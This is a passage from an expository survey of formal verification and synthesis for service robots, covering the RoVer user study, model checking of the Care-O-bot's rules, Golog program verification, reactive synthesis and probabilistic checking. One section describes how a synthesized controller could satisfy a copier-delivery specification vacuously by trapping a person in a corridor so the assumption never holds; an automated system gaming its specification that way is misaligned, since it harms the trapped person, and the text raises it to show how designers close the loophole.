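The farewell norm holds only if the recipient does not keep the robot waiting forever. Without this assumption, the model checker would find a loop in which the robot waits, nobody responds and the robot never says goodbye. Model checkers exclude such loops with a *fairness constraint*, such as GF waiting → GF response, which means that if the robot waits for a response infinitely often, the recipient responds infinitely often.

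This is reasonable if the person is finishing a phone call but false if they have gone home. A robot that followed the verified design exactly could then stand at the desk with its package all weekend. A time limit on waiting would fix this, because the robot would say goodbye and leave whether or not anyone answered.

Like the handover formula, the non-interruption formula has a liveness part, so even with a time limit it would fail if nobody ever came. The weak version of U, written W, drops that part, because φ W ψ also holds if φ continues forever. A later paper from the same group uses W for a similar delivery rule, "Wait W humanReady".

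RoVer also considers every possible event, however unlikely, so it reports many overlaps in speech that might hardly ever happen. The researchers count these as false positives and want to add probabilities, which a later section covers.

### A study with nine students

Porfirio and colleagues tested whether feedback from verification helps people design interactions. Nine students aged 18 to 22, all with at least a semester of programming, designed an information robot for the entrance of a university building. The robot had to wait for visitors, greet them, answer their questions, say goodbye and meet a printed list of norms.

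One item on the list was that visitors should be able to ask further questions if they want to. This is awkward to express in LTL because LTL describes what happens on all traces, while the norm only requires that a further question be possible. The researchers therefore checked the opposite claim, that no further question ever follows a successful answer. If that claim fails, the counterexample is a trace in which a visitor asks again. This shows only that one more question is possible, though the norm allows as many as the visitor likes.

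All nine participants first designed without feedback. Five then saw which norms their design violated and, where RoVer could locate the fault, which part of the design it was in. The other four checked their designs by hand against the list. All nine wrote down the errors they believed they had made. They then tried to fix them without feedback and without trying the design on a robot.

| Measure (mean) | With feedback | Without | Result |
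|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between perceived and actual errors, adjusted for complexity | 0.13 | 0.31 | p = 0.04 |
| Ease of finding errors | 5.05 | 3.44 | p = 0.02 |
| Ease of understanding errors | 5.20 | 3.81 | p = 0.01 |
| Ease of fixing errors | 5.0 | 4.17 | not significant |
| Adjusted time interpreting errors | 23.8 | 19.7 | no improvement |
| Adjusted time fixing errors | 66.0 | 80.0 | no improvement |
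| Effort | 3.70 | 2.75 | no improvement |
| Adjusted change in number of errors | −0.12 | −0.03 | not significant |

The main result is weaker than it looks. Its p-value is from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. The outcome was also close to guaranteed, because the software had just shown five of the participants a list of their errors. A smaller gap shows that they could read the list and believed it. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that their designs improved.

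Participants with feedback reported more effort, which the phrase "no improvement" understates. A two-tailed test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers mention the extra cognitive load of verification.

With nine people, however, one unusual participant can change any of these averages. The group that later received feedback had already made more errors in the design phase, when conditions were the same for everyone. Because of technical problems, the data on time spent fixing errors covered only three people in one group. The study can justify a larger one, but it can't establish whether RoVer leads to better robots. In *Computational Tools for Human-Robot Interaction Design*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues report a separate trial in which people met a real robot running designs made with and without verification. That trial was also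 inconclusive, and they suggest that the norms in RoVer need to match real-world norms more closely.

### Checking the rules of the Care-O-bot

RoVer's example was designed for the purpose, but researchers in Liverpool and Hertfordshire checked the rules of an existing robot, the Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant with an arm and a tray. It works in the sensor-filled Robot House. Its duties are domestic, but answering the door and going where people send it would also be normal work for an office robot.

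The Care-O-bot's decisions come from a database of 31 rules, each with a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray and turns the light white. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) rewrote these as if-then rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. This was fairly direct because Brahms has a similar construct. A program then translated the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker.

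The model also contains the house, a clock and a person. In each hour of an afternoon, the person may watch television, go to the kitchen or the living room, send the robot to either place, or do nothing. The researchers checked four properties:

- If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person sends it to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually comes and asks whether they want to watch together.
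- At 5 p.m., the robot comes to register that medicine is due.

All four rules held. Each check took 20 to 31 seconds and covered about 650,000 to 750,000 states, but needed at least 10 gigabytes of memory. The researchers expected that more rules could exhaust the memory.

They also thought their model of the person was too simple. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) therefore recorded somebody who lived in the house for about four and a half days, and built three more models from the log. The first replays the recorded activities exactly. The full model was too large for SPIN, so they checked the first 21 hours. The second lets the person choose freely among 26 activities. The third also allows activities to overlap, such as taking medicine during a meal, which produced 133 combinations.

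| Model of the person | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| Recorded activities, 21 hours | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| 26 separate activities | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 s |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 s |

All four properties held in every model. The six-option check needs less memory than in 2014, about 0.4 gigabytes, because SPIN compressed its data. The replayed log has few states because the person never has a choice. It covers only one course of events, but engineers can compare it with what the real robot did in those 21 hours, and a mismatch would reveal an error in the model. For the kitchen property, the most detailed model has about 15 times as many states as the simplest and takes 88 times as long to check. Fifteen minutes is acceptable for an overnight check, but the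 models cover only one person in one house.

Webster and colleagues argue that each model gives some assurance that the robot is safe for a single occupant, and that all four together give more. This claim is stronger than the properties support, since none of them concerns collisions or falls. The medicine property covers only what the robot registers internally. A robot that registered at 5 p.m. that the medicine was due but never gave a reminder would satisfy the formula, even though the formula was meant to ensure one. The researchers do describe the four properties as a small subset of the requirements, enough for a proof of concept.

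### When a second model gives a different answer

Agreement among four models of the person is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the model stayed much the same. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues built a different model of the same robot by hand for another model checker, NuSMV. They included two features of the rule system that the 2014 Brahms model left out: every behaviour has a priority, and a behaviour marked as interruptible stops if one with a higher priority becomes due. They also let the sensors change at any moment, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open. In the Brahms model, the doorbell never rang and only one behaviour could become due at a time.

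The new model has 130,593 reachable states, and each check took 6 to 12 seconds. Four of the seven properties were false, including close equivalents of the kitchen and television properties, which had held in the Brahms model. Going to the kitchen is interruptible and has priority 40, lower than the open-fridge alert (60) and answering the door (70), so the robot may never set off for the kitchen or may stop on the way. The robot may also answer the door instead of starting the fridge alert. Once the alert has started, however, nothing can interrupt it, and Dixon and colleagues proved that the robot then always gets to the living room and gives the warning.

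Some of these violations are probably harmless. For example, if the sensors can take any value at any time, the doorbell can ring forever, but a fairness constraint would exclude that. A more serious problem is that the robot cancels any standing instruction to go to the sofa, the table or its charger when the fridge alert ends. Somebody who sends the robot to the sofa just before the fridge alert is due will have to send it again, whatever is assumed about the doorbell.

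Both results are mathematically correct. The Brahms proof is valid for a house in which one thing happens at a time, which is rarely true of a workplace. An engineer who gets four positive results should therefore add competing events to the model before modelling the person in more detail. The number of states is a poor guide to realism, because the smaller NuSMV model revealed faults that the larger Brahms model could not represent.

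### Better models of people, and repairs to the design

The people who know most about how staff behave are often psychologists and human-factors engineers, and few of them can write LTL or Brahms. *RoboScene* (Hendry, Cavalcanti and McCall, 2025) offers a notation for them. It builds on sequence diagrams, which give each participant a vertical line and use arrows between the lines to show who does what, in what order. RoboScene adds constructs for people with different traits, so that an engineer need not assume one standard user. Each diagram has an exact meaning in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for parallel processes in which a special event, *tock*, marks the passing of time. Engineers can therefore connect the diagrams mathematically to a model of the robot's software. Hendry and colleagues demonstrate the notation on an industrial case study. The notation makes assumptions about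 people easier to write and discuss, but checking whether staff behave that way still requires observation.

To reduce the labour of correcting designs, the *Computational Tools* paper describes two ways to generate them. In the first, a designer supplies example courses of the interaction, and a solver builds a program that can produce all of them. Early results suggested that people with no programming experience could create complete, correct designs this way. In the second, the designer supplies norms in LTL, and an algorithm searches for a design that satisfies them, though at the time it could only modify an existing interaction.

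Design repair changes a robot's program in response to what happens after deployment. In a hypothetical case from the paper, the robot waits until the recipient is ready, as its norm requires, but then tries to give the package to somebody who is not paying attention. In 2019, Porfirio and colleagues proposed two remedies, without experimental results. The first scores states of the interaction according to people's words and expressions, and changes the program to raise the expected score while keeping the existing norms. The second derives a new norm from several interactions that failed in the same way, adds it to the list and generates the design again. This approach seems better suited to assurance because engineers can read the new norm and reject it if it is wrong, whereas the expressions used for scoring may have nothing to do with the robot.

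More recent tools, such as VeriPlan, also check plans written by a language model. But it is still hard to build on earlier work. According to Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt in *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language*, researchers have few standard ways to design and validate authoring tools for robots, which makes resources difficult to share. A hospital that has worked out its norms in one tool may have to write them again for the next.

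### From a verified design to a working robot

In RoVer, the model checker examines transition systems, but the robot runs Python functions, one for each microinteraction. The result applies to the robot only if each function behaves like its model. A programmer might write the handover function so that it also says "Here you are". The design would still pass the speech check, even though the robot could talk over the recipient. The functions in a group run at the same time on the robot, but RoVer's models cannot express properties about the order of events in parallel microinteractions.

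The Care-O-bot models are translated from the robot's real rules, which brings them closer to the real program, but each translation can introduce an error. Dixon and colleagues describe their hand translation as potentially error-prone. They also left out delays of a minute or less to keep the model small. The robot shows a yellow light while it moves and a white one when it has stopped, and its rules include short waits so that the white light does not come on too early. In a model without these waits, each action finishes before the next begins, so the light is always right. On the real robot, a missing wait could turn the light white while the robot is still moving, and somebody could step forward thinking it was safe.

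Webster and colleagues' check also misses sensor faults, because they stated their properties in terms of what the robot and the house register as true and assumed that the sensors are completely accurate. If the pressure sensor in the sofa fails, the television property still holds in the model, but the robot does not ask anyone about television.

Generating the code from the verified model would remove one source of error. Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi, in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human Robot Interactions*, do this with an automatic transformation and a software layer that connects the result to a real robot or a virtual environment. Engineers then have to trust the transformation instead of each programmer, which is worthwhile if many robots use it. Generating the code does not help with a broken sofa sensor, or with a recipient who behaves in a way the model excludes.

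## Proving properties of a whole robot program, or generating one that has them

Translating a robot's rules for a model checker can introduce errors, and two translations of the Care-O-bot's rules gave different answers. Engineers can avoid the translation by writing the robot program in a language with an exact logical meaning. They can then prove properties of the program itself, or leave parts of it open and have an algorithm fill them in. Golog, a language for high-level robot control, allows both.

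### The coffee robot in Golog

A Golog program is based on a logical theory of what the robot's actions do. *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs* (Claßen and Lakemeyer, 2008) uses the example of an office robot that brings people coffee on request. The robot can take the next request, from person p, out of a queue (*selectRequest(p)*), get a cup from the machine (*pickupCoffee*), deliver the cup to p (*bringCoffee(p)*), or do nothing for a while (*wait*). The people in the office perform a fifth action, *requestCoffee(p)*.

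The theory consists of a starting situation (the queue is empty and the robot holds no coffee), a condition for each action, and a rule for each fact that actions can change. For example, the robot can pick up coffee only if it isn't already holding some, and a person can send a request only if the queue has room. Under the rule for holding coffee, the robot holds coffee after any action if that action was *pickupCoffee*, or if it held coffee before and the action was not *bringCoffee*. The engineer does not have to list the actions that don't affect the coffee, such as a new request, because the rule already covers them.

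Programs combine actions by means of a few constructs. In the table, δ stands for any program.

| Construct | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Test | φ? | Continue only if φ is true |
| Sequence | δ₁; δ₂ | Run δ₁, then δ₂ |
| Nondeterministic choice | δ₁ ∣ δ₂ | Run either δ₁ or δ₂ |
| Choice of argument | πp. δ | Run δ for some object p |
| Iteration | δ* | Run δ any number of times, including none |
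| Concurrency | δ₁ ∥ δ₂ | Run both, with their actions interleaved |

More familiar commands are abbreviations. "If φ then δ₁ else δ₂" stands for (φ?; δ₁) ∣ (¬φ?; δ₂). Only one of the two tests can succeed, so no real choice remains. With a similar abbreviation for endless loops, the coffee robot's program is short:

```
loop
    if the queue is not empty
        πp. selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p)
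    else
        wait
```

Claßen and Lakemeyer model the people as a second endless program, which runs concurrently with this program and can send a request from anyone whenever the queue has room.

### Checking the coffee robot

Model checkers such as SPIN need a finite number of states. The coffee robot has infinitely many, because the theory sets no limit on how many people might ask for coffee. Claßen and Lakemeyer therefore draw a graph of the program alone. Each node stands for the part of the program that remains to be run, and each edge stands for an action the program allows at that point.

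| Node | What the robot can do next |
|---|---|
| Start of loop | If the queue is empty, wait and return to the start; otherwise select a request |
| Request selected | Pick up coffee |
| Coffee in hand | Bring the coffee and return to the start |

People can send a request at any node if the queue has room, which leaves the robot's program where it was.

Claßen and Lakemeyer use the graph to check the property "it is possible that no request is ever served". For each node, their algorithm works out when the robot can carry on forever without selecting a request. It begins with the assumption that this is always possible and then removes cases:

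1. Label every node with the condition that the last action was not a selection.
2. For each node, work out when at least one next action leads to a situation that meets the label of the node it reaches.
3. Add this to the node's label, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

The final labels are a *fixpoint*, meaning that another round would not change them. Step 2 uses *regression*, which replaces a condition on the situation after an action with an equivalent condition on the situation before it. For example, if the queue has two places, "the queue is not full after a new request" becomes "the queue is empty now".

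The table shows the computation for a queue with two places. The numbers are the queue lengths for which an endless run without a selection has not yet been ruled out.

| Round | Start of loop | Request selected | Coffee in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

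Round 1 removes the case where the queue is full at the start of the loop, because nobody can send another request and the program does not allow waiting, so the robot has to select one. Round 2 removes the case where the queue holds one request, because either the robot selects it or somebody sends another, which fills the queue. The later rounds carry these results back to the other two nodes. The robot can therefore go on forever without serving anyone only if the queue is empty at the start of the loop. The queue is empty when the program starts, and it may be that nobody ever requests coffee, so the property holds.

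The algorithm never lists people by name. It makes no difference who is in the queue, so three cases (empty, one request, full) are enough.

The robot's owner will care more that every request is eventually served. Claßen and Lakemeyer formalize this as follows: whenever p sends a request, the robot eventually selects it. They state that this property holds, but their algorithm cannot check it. In the formulas the algorithm accepts, an "eventually" inside an "always" would refer to a fresh run of the whole program, not to the rest of the current run.

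The property holds because people can delay the robot by sending requests, but only until the queue is full. After that, only the robot can act, so it finishes its delivery and takes the first request in the queue. Each time it takes one, the others move up one place, so the robot eventually takes every request.

This argument depends on the limited queue. If the queue were unlimited, the model would include a run in which people send requests forever and the robot never acts, and the engineer would need a fairness constraint to exclude it. But because nobody in the model can send a request to a full queue, the property doesn't cover a person who presses the button at a busy time and gets no response. The property also covers only the selection of a request. In the model, the robot always delivers the coffee after selecting a request, but a real robot might spill it.

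### Why no method works for every program

The computation for the coffee robot ended after five rounds, but it was not guaranteed to end. After each round, the algorithm has to decide whether the new labels mean the same as the old ones. The labels are formulas of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is", and no procedure can decide for all such formulas whether two of them mean the same. With other programs, the labels might keep changing forever.

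No algorithm can decide for every Golog program whether it ever reaches a state marked "finished". Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, trace this limit partly to Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer with unlimited memory. A Golog program can imitate a Turing machine by using objects as memory cells and changing the facts about them. An algorithm that could decide for every Golog program whether it ever finishes could therefore also decide for every computer program whether it ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

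A problem like this is called *undecidable*, because no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Individual programs can still be easy to check, as the coffee robot's was. But if a tool has been running all weekend, the engineer cannot tell whether it will ever finish.

### What a programmer has to give up

In *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions*, Zarrieß and Claßen make the problem decidable by combining the first three restrictions in the table. Later work found alternatives to the restriction on effects.

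| Restriction | What it requires | What the programmer cannot write |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable logic | Formulas use at most two variables, though they can count objects | A three-way relation such as "x sent parcel y to z" |
| Ground actions | The program names every object it acts on | "Serve anyone who asks", without a list of people |
| Local effects | An action changes facts only about the objects named in it | "Driving to room 12 moves every cup on the tray" |
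| Acyclic effects | An action can affect other objects, but which ones must not depend, even indirectly, on the fact that changes | "Everyone next to a person who has heard the announcement now hears it too" |
| Flat effects | The description of the affected objects contains no "some" or "every" | "Everything in some box on the tray moves" |
| Bounded objects | Only a limited number of objects play a part in any one situation | A queue or visitor log of unlimited length |
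| Finite domain | The engineer lists every object in advance | An unexpected visitor |
| Finite traces | Every run ends | The coffee robot's endless loop |

A programmer does not have to accept all of these restrictions. Local effects are a special case of acyclic effects, and flat effects are an alternative to both. For example, a master switch that turns every lit lamp off and every unlit lamp on breaks the acyclic rule, because what happens to each lamp depends on whether it is already on. Its effect is still flat, because the description of the affected lamps needs no "some" or "every". The last two restrictions in the table are for programs with time limits.

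To meet the requirement for ground actions, the coffee robot's programmer would have to replace "some p" with a choice among named people, such as *selectRequest(Ann)* ∣ *selectRequest(Ben)*. Adding a new member of staff would then require a change to the program and a new proof. This is tolerable in a small office but doesn't suit a reception desk.

Zarrieß and Claßen can check properties such as "every request is eventually served", written in CTL*, a logic that includes LTL and can also express what is merely possible. Their method works because a program with named actions and local effects can change only finitely many facts. The method sorts the infinitely many possible worlds into finitely many types, so that worlds of the same type satisfy the same properties, and then applies ordinary model checking to the types. The engineer can leave some facts about the world unspecified, and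 the proof covers all the possibilities.

A decidable problem can still take a very long time to solve. Zarrieß and Claßen prove an upper bound on the time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) rises from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 quintillion at n = 6. This bound is for the worst case, and many programs will take far less time.

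### Programs with time limits

Picking up a cup is a single action in Golog, but a real robot can do it only if its camera has been on long enough to find the cup. Hofmann and Schupp (2022), in *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints*, keep such details out of the main program and state them separately in metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. The formula F≤5 φ means that φ holds at some point within the next five seconds. If the camera takes five seconds to start, G(switchOn → ¬F≤5 grasp) means that the robot must not grasp anything during that time. A maintenance program that operates the camera runs alongside the main program, and an algorithm generates a controller that determines which action comes next and when.

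Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, explains why leaving the camera to a lower layer of software can fail. The lower layer would switch on the camera only when it received the command to grasp, so the robot would have to wait each time. One robot he describes also has to calibrate its arm by moving it around, which is unsafe near obstacles. It should calibrate before it drives up to a table, but the lower layer has no information about where the robot is going next. Engineers also cannot prove that a robot never lifts a heavy object for more than ten seconds if their model leaves out the arm.

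Hofmann and Schupp obtain a decidable problem only for finite domains and finite runs, because MTL is undecidable over infinite traces. They also restrict how formulas can refer to time. A program can reset clocks and compare them with fixed numbers, but it cannot use arbitrary expressions about time, which make the problem undecidable even in finite settings. The coffee robot's working day would have to end, perhaps at six o'clock, and "eventually" would mean "before the end of the day".

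According to Hofmann, this approach does not scale well even with these restrictions. He therefore offers a second approach, which makes simplifying assumptions so that engineers can use existing tools for timed systems. He reports that it scales in several scenarios. His thesis also covers programs with noisy sensors, which are discussed in the next section.

### Synthesis as a game

The camera controller is an example of synthesis. In synthesis for a Golog program, an algorithm makes the choices that the program leaves to the robot, so that the result satisfies the specification.

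If only the robot acted, synthesis would be much like model checking. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a search like the model checker's, but for a path that satisfies the formula instead of one that violates it. The actions along this path are the robot's plan.

A single path is not enough when people are around, because they may do something the plan does not cover. *Reactive synthesis* therefore treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment, meaning everything the robot does not control. A strategy determines what the robot does in each situation, and it is a winning strategy if the specification holds whatever the environment does.

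Hofmann and Claßen apply this idea to Golog. One of their examples is a robot that moves boxes from one shelf to another. A box may contain fragile objects, which break if it falls, unless it also contains bubble wrap. The robot chooses whether to add bubble wrap, and the environment chooses whether the box falls. The algorithm looks for situations from which the robot can be sure of success, working backwards from the goal:

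1. If the box is on the second shelf and its contents are intact, the robot has succeeded.
2. If the robot is carrying a box with bubble wrap, it can still be sure of success, because nothing breaks if the box falls.
3. If it is carrying fragile objects without bubble wrap, it cannot be sure, because the box may fall.
4. If the box is still on the first shelf, the robot can be sure of success, because it can add bubble wrap before it lifts the box.

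The robot therefore has a winning strategy, which is to add bubble wrap to any box that contains something fragile. Hofmann and Claßen's definition lets a strategy depend on facts the engineer did not know in advance, such as whether the box contains glass. A robot that cannot find this out would have to add bubble wrap to every box.

In many synthesis methods, the robot and the environment take turns. Hofmann and Claßen instead let the environment act any number of times before the robot responds, so three people can order coffee while the robot is at the machine. The robot's strategy cannot exclude any of the environment's actions. It relies on the environment eventually stopping, so there is no guarantee for an office where people never stop making requests.

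### When no strategy exists

Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel to a meeting room but must never be there during a meeting. No program can guarantee both, because the robot has to enter the room to deliver the parcel and people can start a meeting while it is inside. A specification like this is *unrealisable*, which means that every possible program would fail in this model, whereas a counterexample from a model checker shows only that one design fails. FRET can check whether a set of requirements is realisable.

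This result is more useful to designers if they also know how the environment wins. Here, it wins by starting a meeting as soon as the robot is inside. The specification may require too much, or the model may allow people to do things they never do. Tumova and colleagues add that some synthesis methods are incomplete, so they can fail to find a strategy even when one exists.

The remedies in their survey include weakening the requirement and adding an assumption about people, both already used for the meeting room. Designers can also minimize the violation, so that a robot in the room when a meeting starts leaves as quickly as it can, or give the robot a new skill, such as putting parcels on a shelf outside the door.

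Leaving the parcel on the shelf is the only option that keeps the robot out of every meeting without relying on people to cooperate. The recipient then has to collect it, so "delivered" no longer means that the parcel has reached them.

### Assumptions that a robot can make false

When designers add an assumption, the specification takes the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". General Reactivity (1), or GR(1), is a widely used class of such specifications that allows starting conditions, rules for each step, and events that must happen again and again. Tumova and colleagues explain that GR(1) avoids one of the most computationally demanding steps of synthesis for full LTL, constructing an automaton from the formula.

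The "if … then" form has a loophole, because an implication is also true when its first part is false. Suppose a robot delivers paper to a copier at the closed end of a narrow corridor. It needs the copier to be free, so the designer assumes that people finish copying and leave:

GF copierFree → GF delivered

A robot could satisfy this formula without delivering any paper by driving up behind somebody at the copier and staying there. The person could not get out, so the copier would never be free, and the formula would be true because its assumption was false. A synthesis algorithm has no reason to prefer this strategy, but the formula permits it, and it may well be simpler than making deliveries. The meeting-room requirement was also trivially true in a model without meetings, but that was due to a mistake in the model, not the robot's behaviour.

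The designer can close the loophole by requiring the robot never to block anyone's way out, whether or not the assumption holds:

G ¬blockingExit ∧ (GF copierFree → GF delivered)

The designer can also assume only that people will leave the copier if the robot gives them room. The robot then cannot make the assumption false by blocking the corridor.

Both repairs require the designer to notice the problem. A more general precaution is to check that, from every state the finished controller can reach, people can still do what the assumption expects. CTL* can express this property, but LTL cannot. The check covers only cases in which the robot makes the assumption false. People may also choose to break the assumption, and those cases should be handled by monitoring the robot in service.

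### How large a problem synthesis can handle

Hofmann and Claßen tested their method on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Besides the warehouse robot, they used a robot that collects dirty dishes from rooms and puts them in a dishwasher. The environment decides when and where dirty dishes appear, and the robot has to make sure that, from some point on, no room contains any.

| Problem | States in the game | States in the strategy | Time |
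|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes: 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 16 | 2.6 s |
| Dishes: 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 87 | 69 s |
| Dishes: 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 413 | 31 min |
| Dishes: 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 128 | 2.6 min |
| Dishes: 1 room, 3 dishes | – | – | no result in 2 h |
| Dishes: 2 rooms, 2 dishes | – | – | no result in 2 h |
| Warehouse: 1 box | 162 | 46 | 12 s |
| Warehouse: 2 boxes | 7,584 | 2,038 | 3 h 42 min |
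| Warehouse: 3 boxes | – | – | no result in 4 h |

These problems are tiny, and even simpler than they look. Each dish can become dirty only once, so the robot never has to handle a cup that someone reuses. The warehouse requirement covers the contents of one particular box, so the strategy for two boxes can meet the requirement while breaking everything in the other box.

A faster computer would not help much. The second box multiplied the computation time by about 1,100, and if a third did the same, the computation would take almost six months. Hofmann and Claßen explain that the method goes through every order in which the robot could move the boxes, although the order makes no difference. They suggest extending the method to recognize such symmetries.

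SPIN checked more than 4 million states of the Care-O-bot model in about 15 minutes, but that is not quite comparable with Hofmann and Claßen's method. A single state in their game can stand for infinitely many worlds, with any number of objects in the box, and a theorem prover has to reason about them. SPIN also only had to check a design, not generate one. Hofmann and Claßen's experiments show that their method works, and are a good reason to use it where the number of objects is unknown. An ordinary finite model is probably better for an office with a fixed list of rooms and staff.

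Scale is a problem for the whole field. Tumova and colleagues write in their June 2026 survey that the automaton for an LTL formula can be exponentially larger than the formula, and that some formulas need a doubly exponential one when the environment is uncertain. Methods that plan only a short way ahead, or explore a sample of the possibilities, can handle larger problems, but they often give weaker guarantees of finding a strategy where one exists. Having several robots work together makes the problem harder, because their possible states multiply.

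In a strategy, "drive to room 12" is also a single move, so the movement needs a separate guarantee. One technique in the survey, the *control barrier function*, measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule. If the rule is to stay at least 1.2 metres from people, for example, the function can be the distance to the nearest person minus 1.2 metres. The controller chooses only movements that keep this value from falling below zero. This can conflict with reaching the destination, for instance if somebody is standing in the doorway. Finding a valid function for a robot with limited speed and braking power is still an open problem.

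### How synthesis treats people

Tumova and colleagues expect formal synthesis to be especially useful for robots that work close to people, though they describe this mostly as an opportunity. The research they cite treats people in different ways. Some methods assume an adversary who always does the worst thing for the robot, which gives the strongest guarantee but makes tasks like the meeting-room delivery impossible. Others treat the person as a partner who shares control, which makes a strategy easier to find but dependent on the partner's help. Others model people's behaviour as uncertain. A few use feedback instead of a model of the person, either from the person to the robot, as in some work on handovers, or from the robot to the person.

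People also change what they are doing while the robot works. According to the survey, a robot that prepares for every possible change can be very inefficient, both in computation and in how it does its job. A robot that reacts only when something changes may have no strategy left that satisfies the specification. For example, a robot with ten minutes to deliver a parcel may miss the deadline if it looks for another route only after somebody has blocked the corridor.

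## Putting probabilities on faulty sensors and unpredictable people

A reception robot has to find out whom each visitor wants to see. Its speech recognition gets a request right nine times in ten, and it may ask up to three times. If an engineer checks F served on a model of this robot, the model checker returns a counterexample in which all three attempts fail. This happens to only about one visitor in a thousand, but no change to the program can rule it out while the recognition is imperfect. RWTH Aachen's project description *Verifying decision-theoretic Golog programs with partial observability* explains that noisy sensors and motors usually make absolute guarantees impossible, but that engineers can still verify that a property holds with a certain likelihood. For example, they could check that the robot serves a visitor with probability at least 0.95, rather than that it serves every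 visitor.

If the requirement is that something never happens, the engineer has to state a period, such as a single visit or a month of service. A robot that fails one visitor in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of serving a thousand visitors without a failure, and over an endless run that chance falls to zero.

### Markov chains and decision processes

A *Markov chain* is a transition system in which every transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present one. For the reception robot, suppose one visitor in ten leaves after each failed attempt.

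| State | Served | Next attempt | Not served |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second attempt | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Third attempt | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |

The requirement is P ≥ 0.95 [F served], written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It holds if the traces that satisfy F served have a total probability of at least 0.95. A model checker can work this out backwards:

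1. From the third attempt, the probability of success is 0.9.
2. From the second, it is 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.981.
3. From the first, it is 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.981, or about 0.988.

If every visitor waited, the probability would be 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The requirement holds in both cases.

The engineer may not know how many visitors leave. A *Markov decision process* can leave this open, because a state can have several options without probabilities for the choice between them. Each option leads to the next states with known probabilities. A *policy* specifies how every choice is made, which turns the process into a Markov chain, and the requirement has to hold for every policy. If leaving is an open choice, the probability of success lies between 0.9 (everyone leaves after the first failure) and 0.999 (everyone waits), so the requirement fails. The engineer can also calculate that the requirement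 holds as long as no more than about 47 percent of visitors leave after each failed attempt. A few mornings of observation at the reception desk would probably show whether the true figure is close to that.

The open choices can also be the robot's, such as whether to ask again or phone a colleague. A tool can then search for the policy most likely to succeed, which is a form of synthesis. PRISM is a well-known model checker for such models. Researchers also used it for the handover robot BERT 2, described in a later section.

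### Failures that come together

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. But if the recogniser cannot handle a visitor's accent, it will probably fail all three times. In each row of the table, the robot recognises 90 percent of first attempts.

| Whom the robot misunderstands | Success if all wait | Success if one in ten leaves | Second attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
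| Anyone, at random | 0.999 | 0.988 | 90% |
| 5% of visitors always, the others now and then | 0.950 | 0.945 | 47% |
| The same 10% of visitors always | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0% |

The 0.950 in the second row is rounded up from 0.9499, so the requirement narrowly fails there even if everyone waits. All three rows would give the same results in a test that records only first attempts, so engineers need to measure how often a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

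Adding the type of visitor to the state corrects the model by making it a Markov chain again. The robot is harder to correct, because asking again does little good if the visitor's accent or a noisy coffee machine is still there. A touchscreen would probably help more than a fourth attempt because it fails for different reasons.

### Programs that act on what the robot believes

A Markov chain describes the robot as an outside observer would, but the robot's program has no access to the true state and must choose actions using its sensor readings. *Belief programs*, which Belle and Levesque proposed in 2015, are Golog programs in which every action and sensor reading may be noisy. Their tests refer to the robot's "beliefs", meaning the probabilities it assigns to facts. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) defines what it means for such a program to have a probabilistic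 property.

In one example, a robot looks for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. The robot starts at 0 but considers 0 and 1 equally likely. When it tries to move one unit east, it succeeds half the time and otherwise stays where it is. Its coffee sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 at the coffee, 0.1 one unit away and 0 anywhere else. In the robot's own model, however, the sensor is perfect. The program makes the robot keep sensing and moving until it is certain that it has reached position 2.

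Liu and Lakemeyer calculate the probability that the robot becomes certain within two steps:

1. The robot tries to move. It now assigns probability 1/4 to position 0, 1/2 to position 1 and 1/4 to position 2.
2. The sensor gives a positive reading. Since the robot's model treats the sensor as perfect, the robot rules out positions 0 and 1 and is certain that it is at 2.

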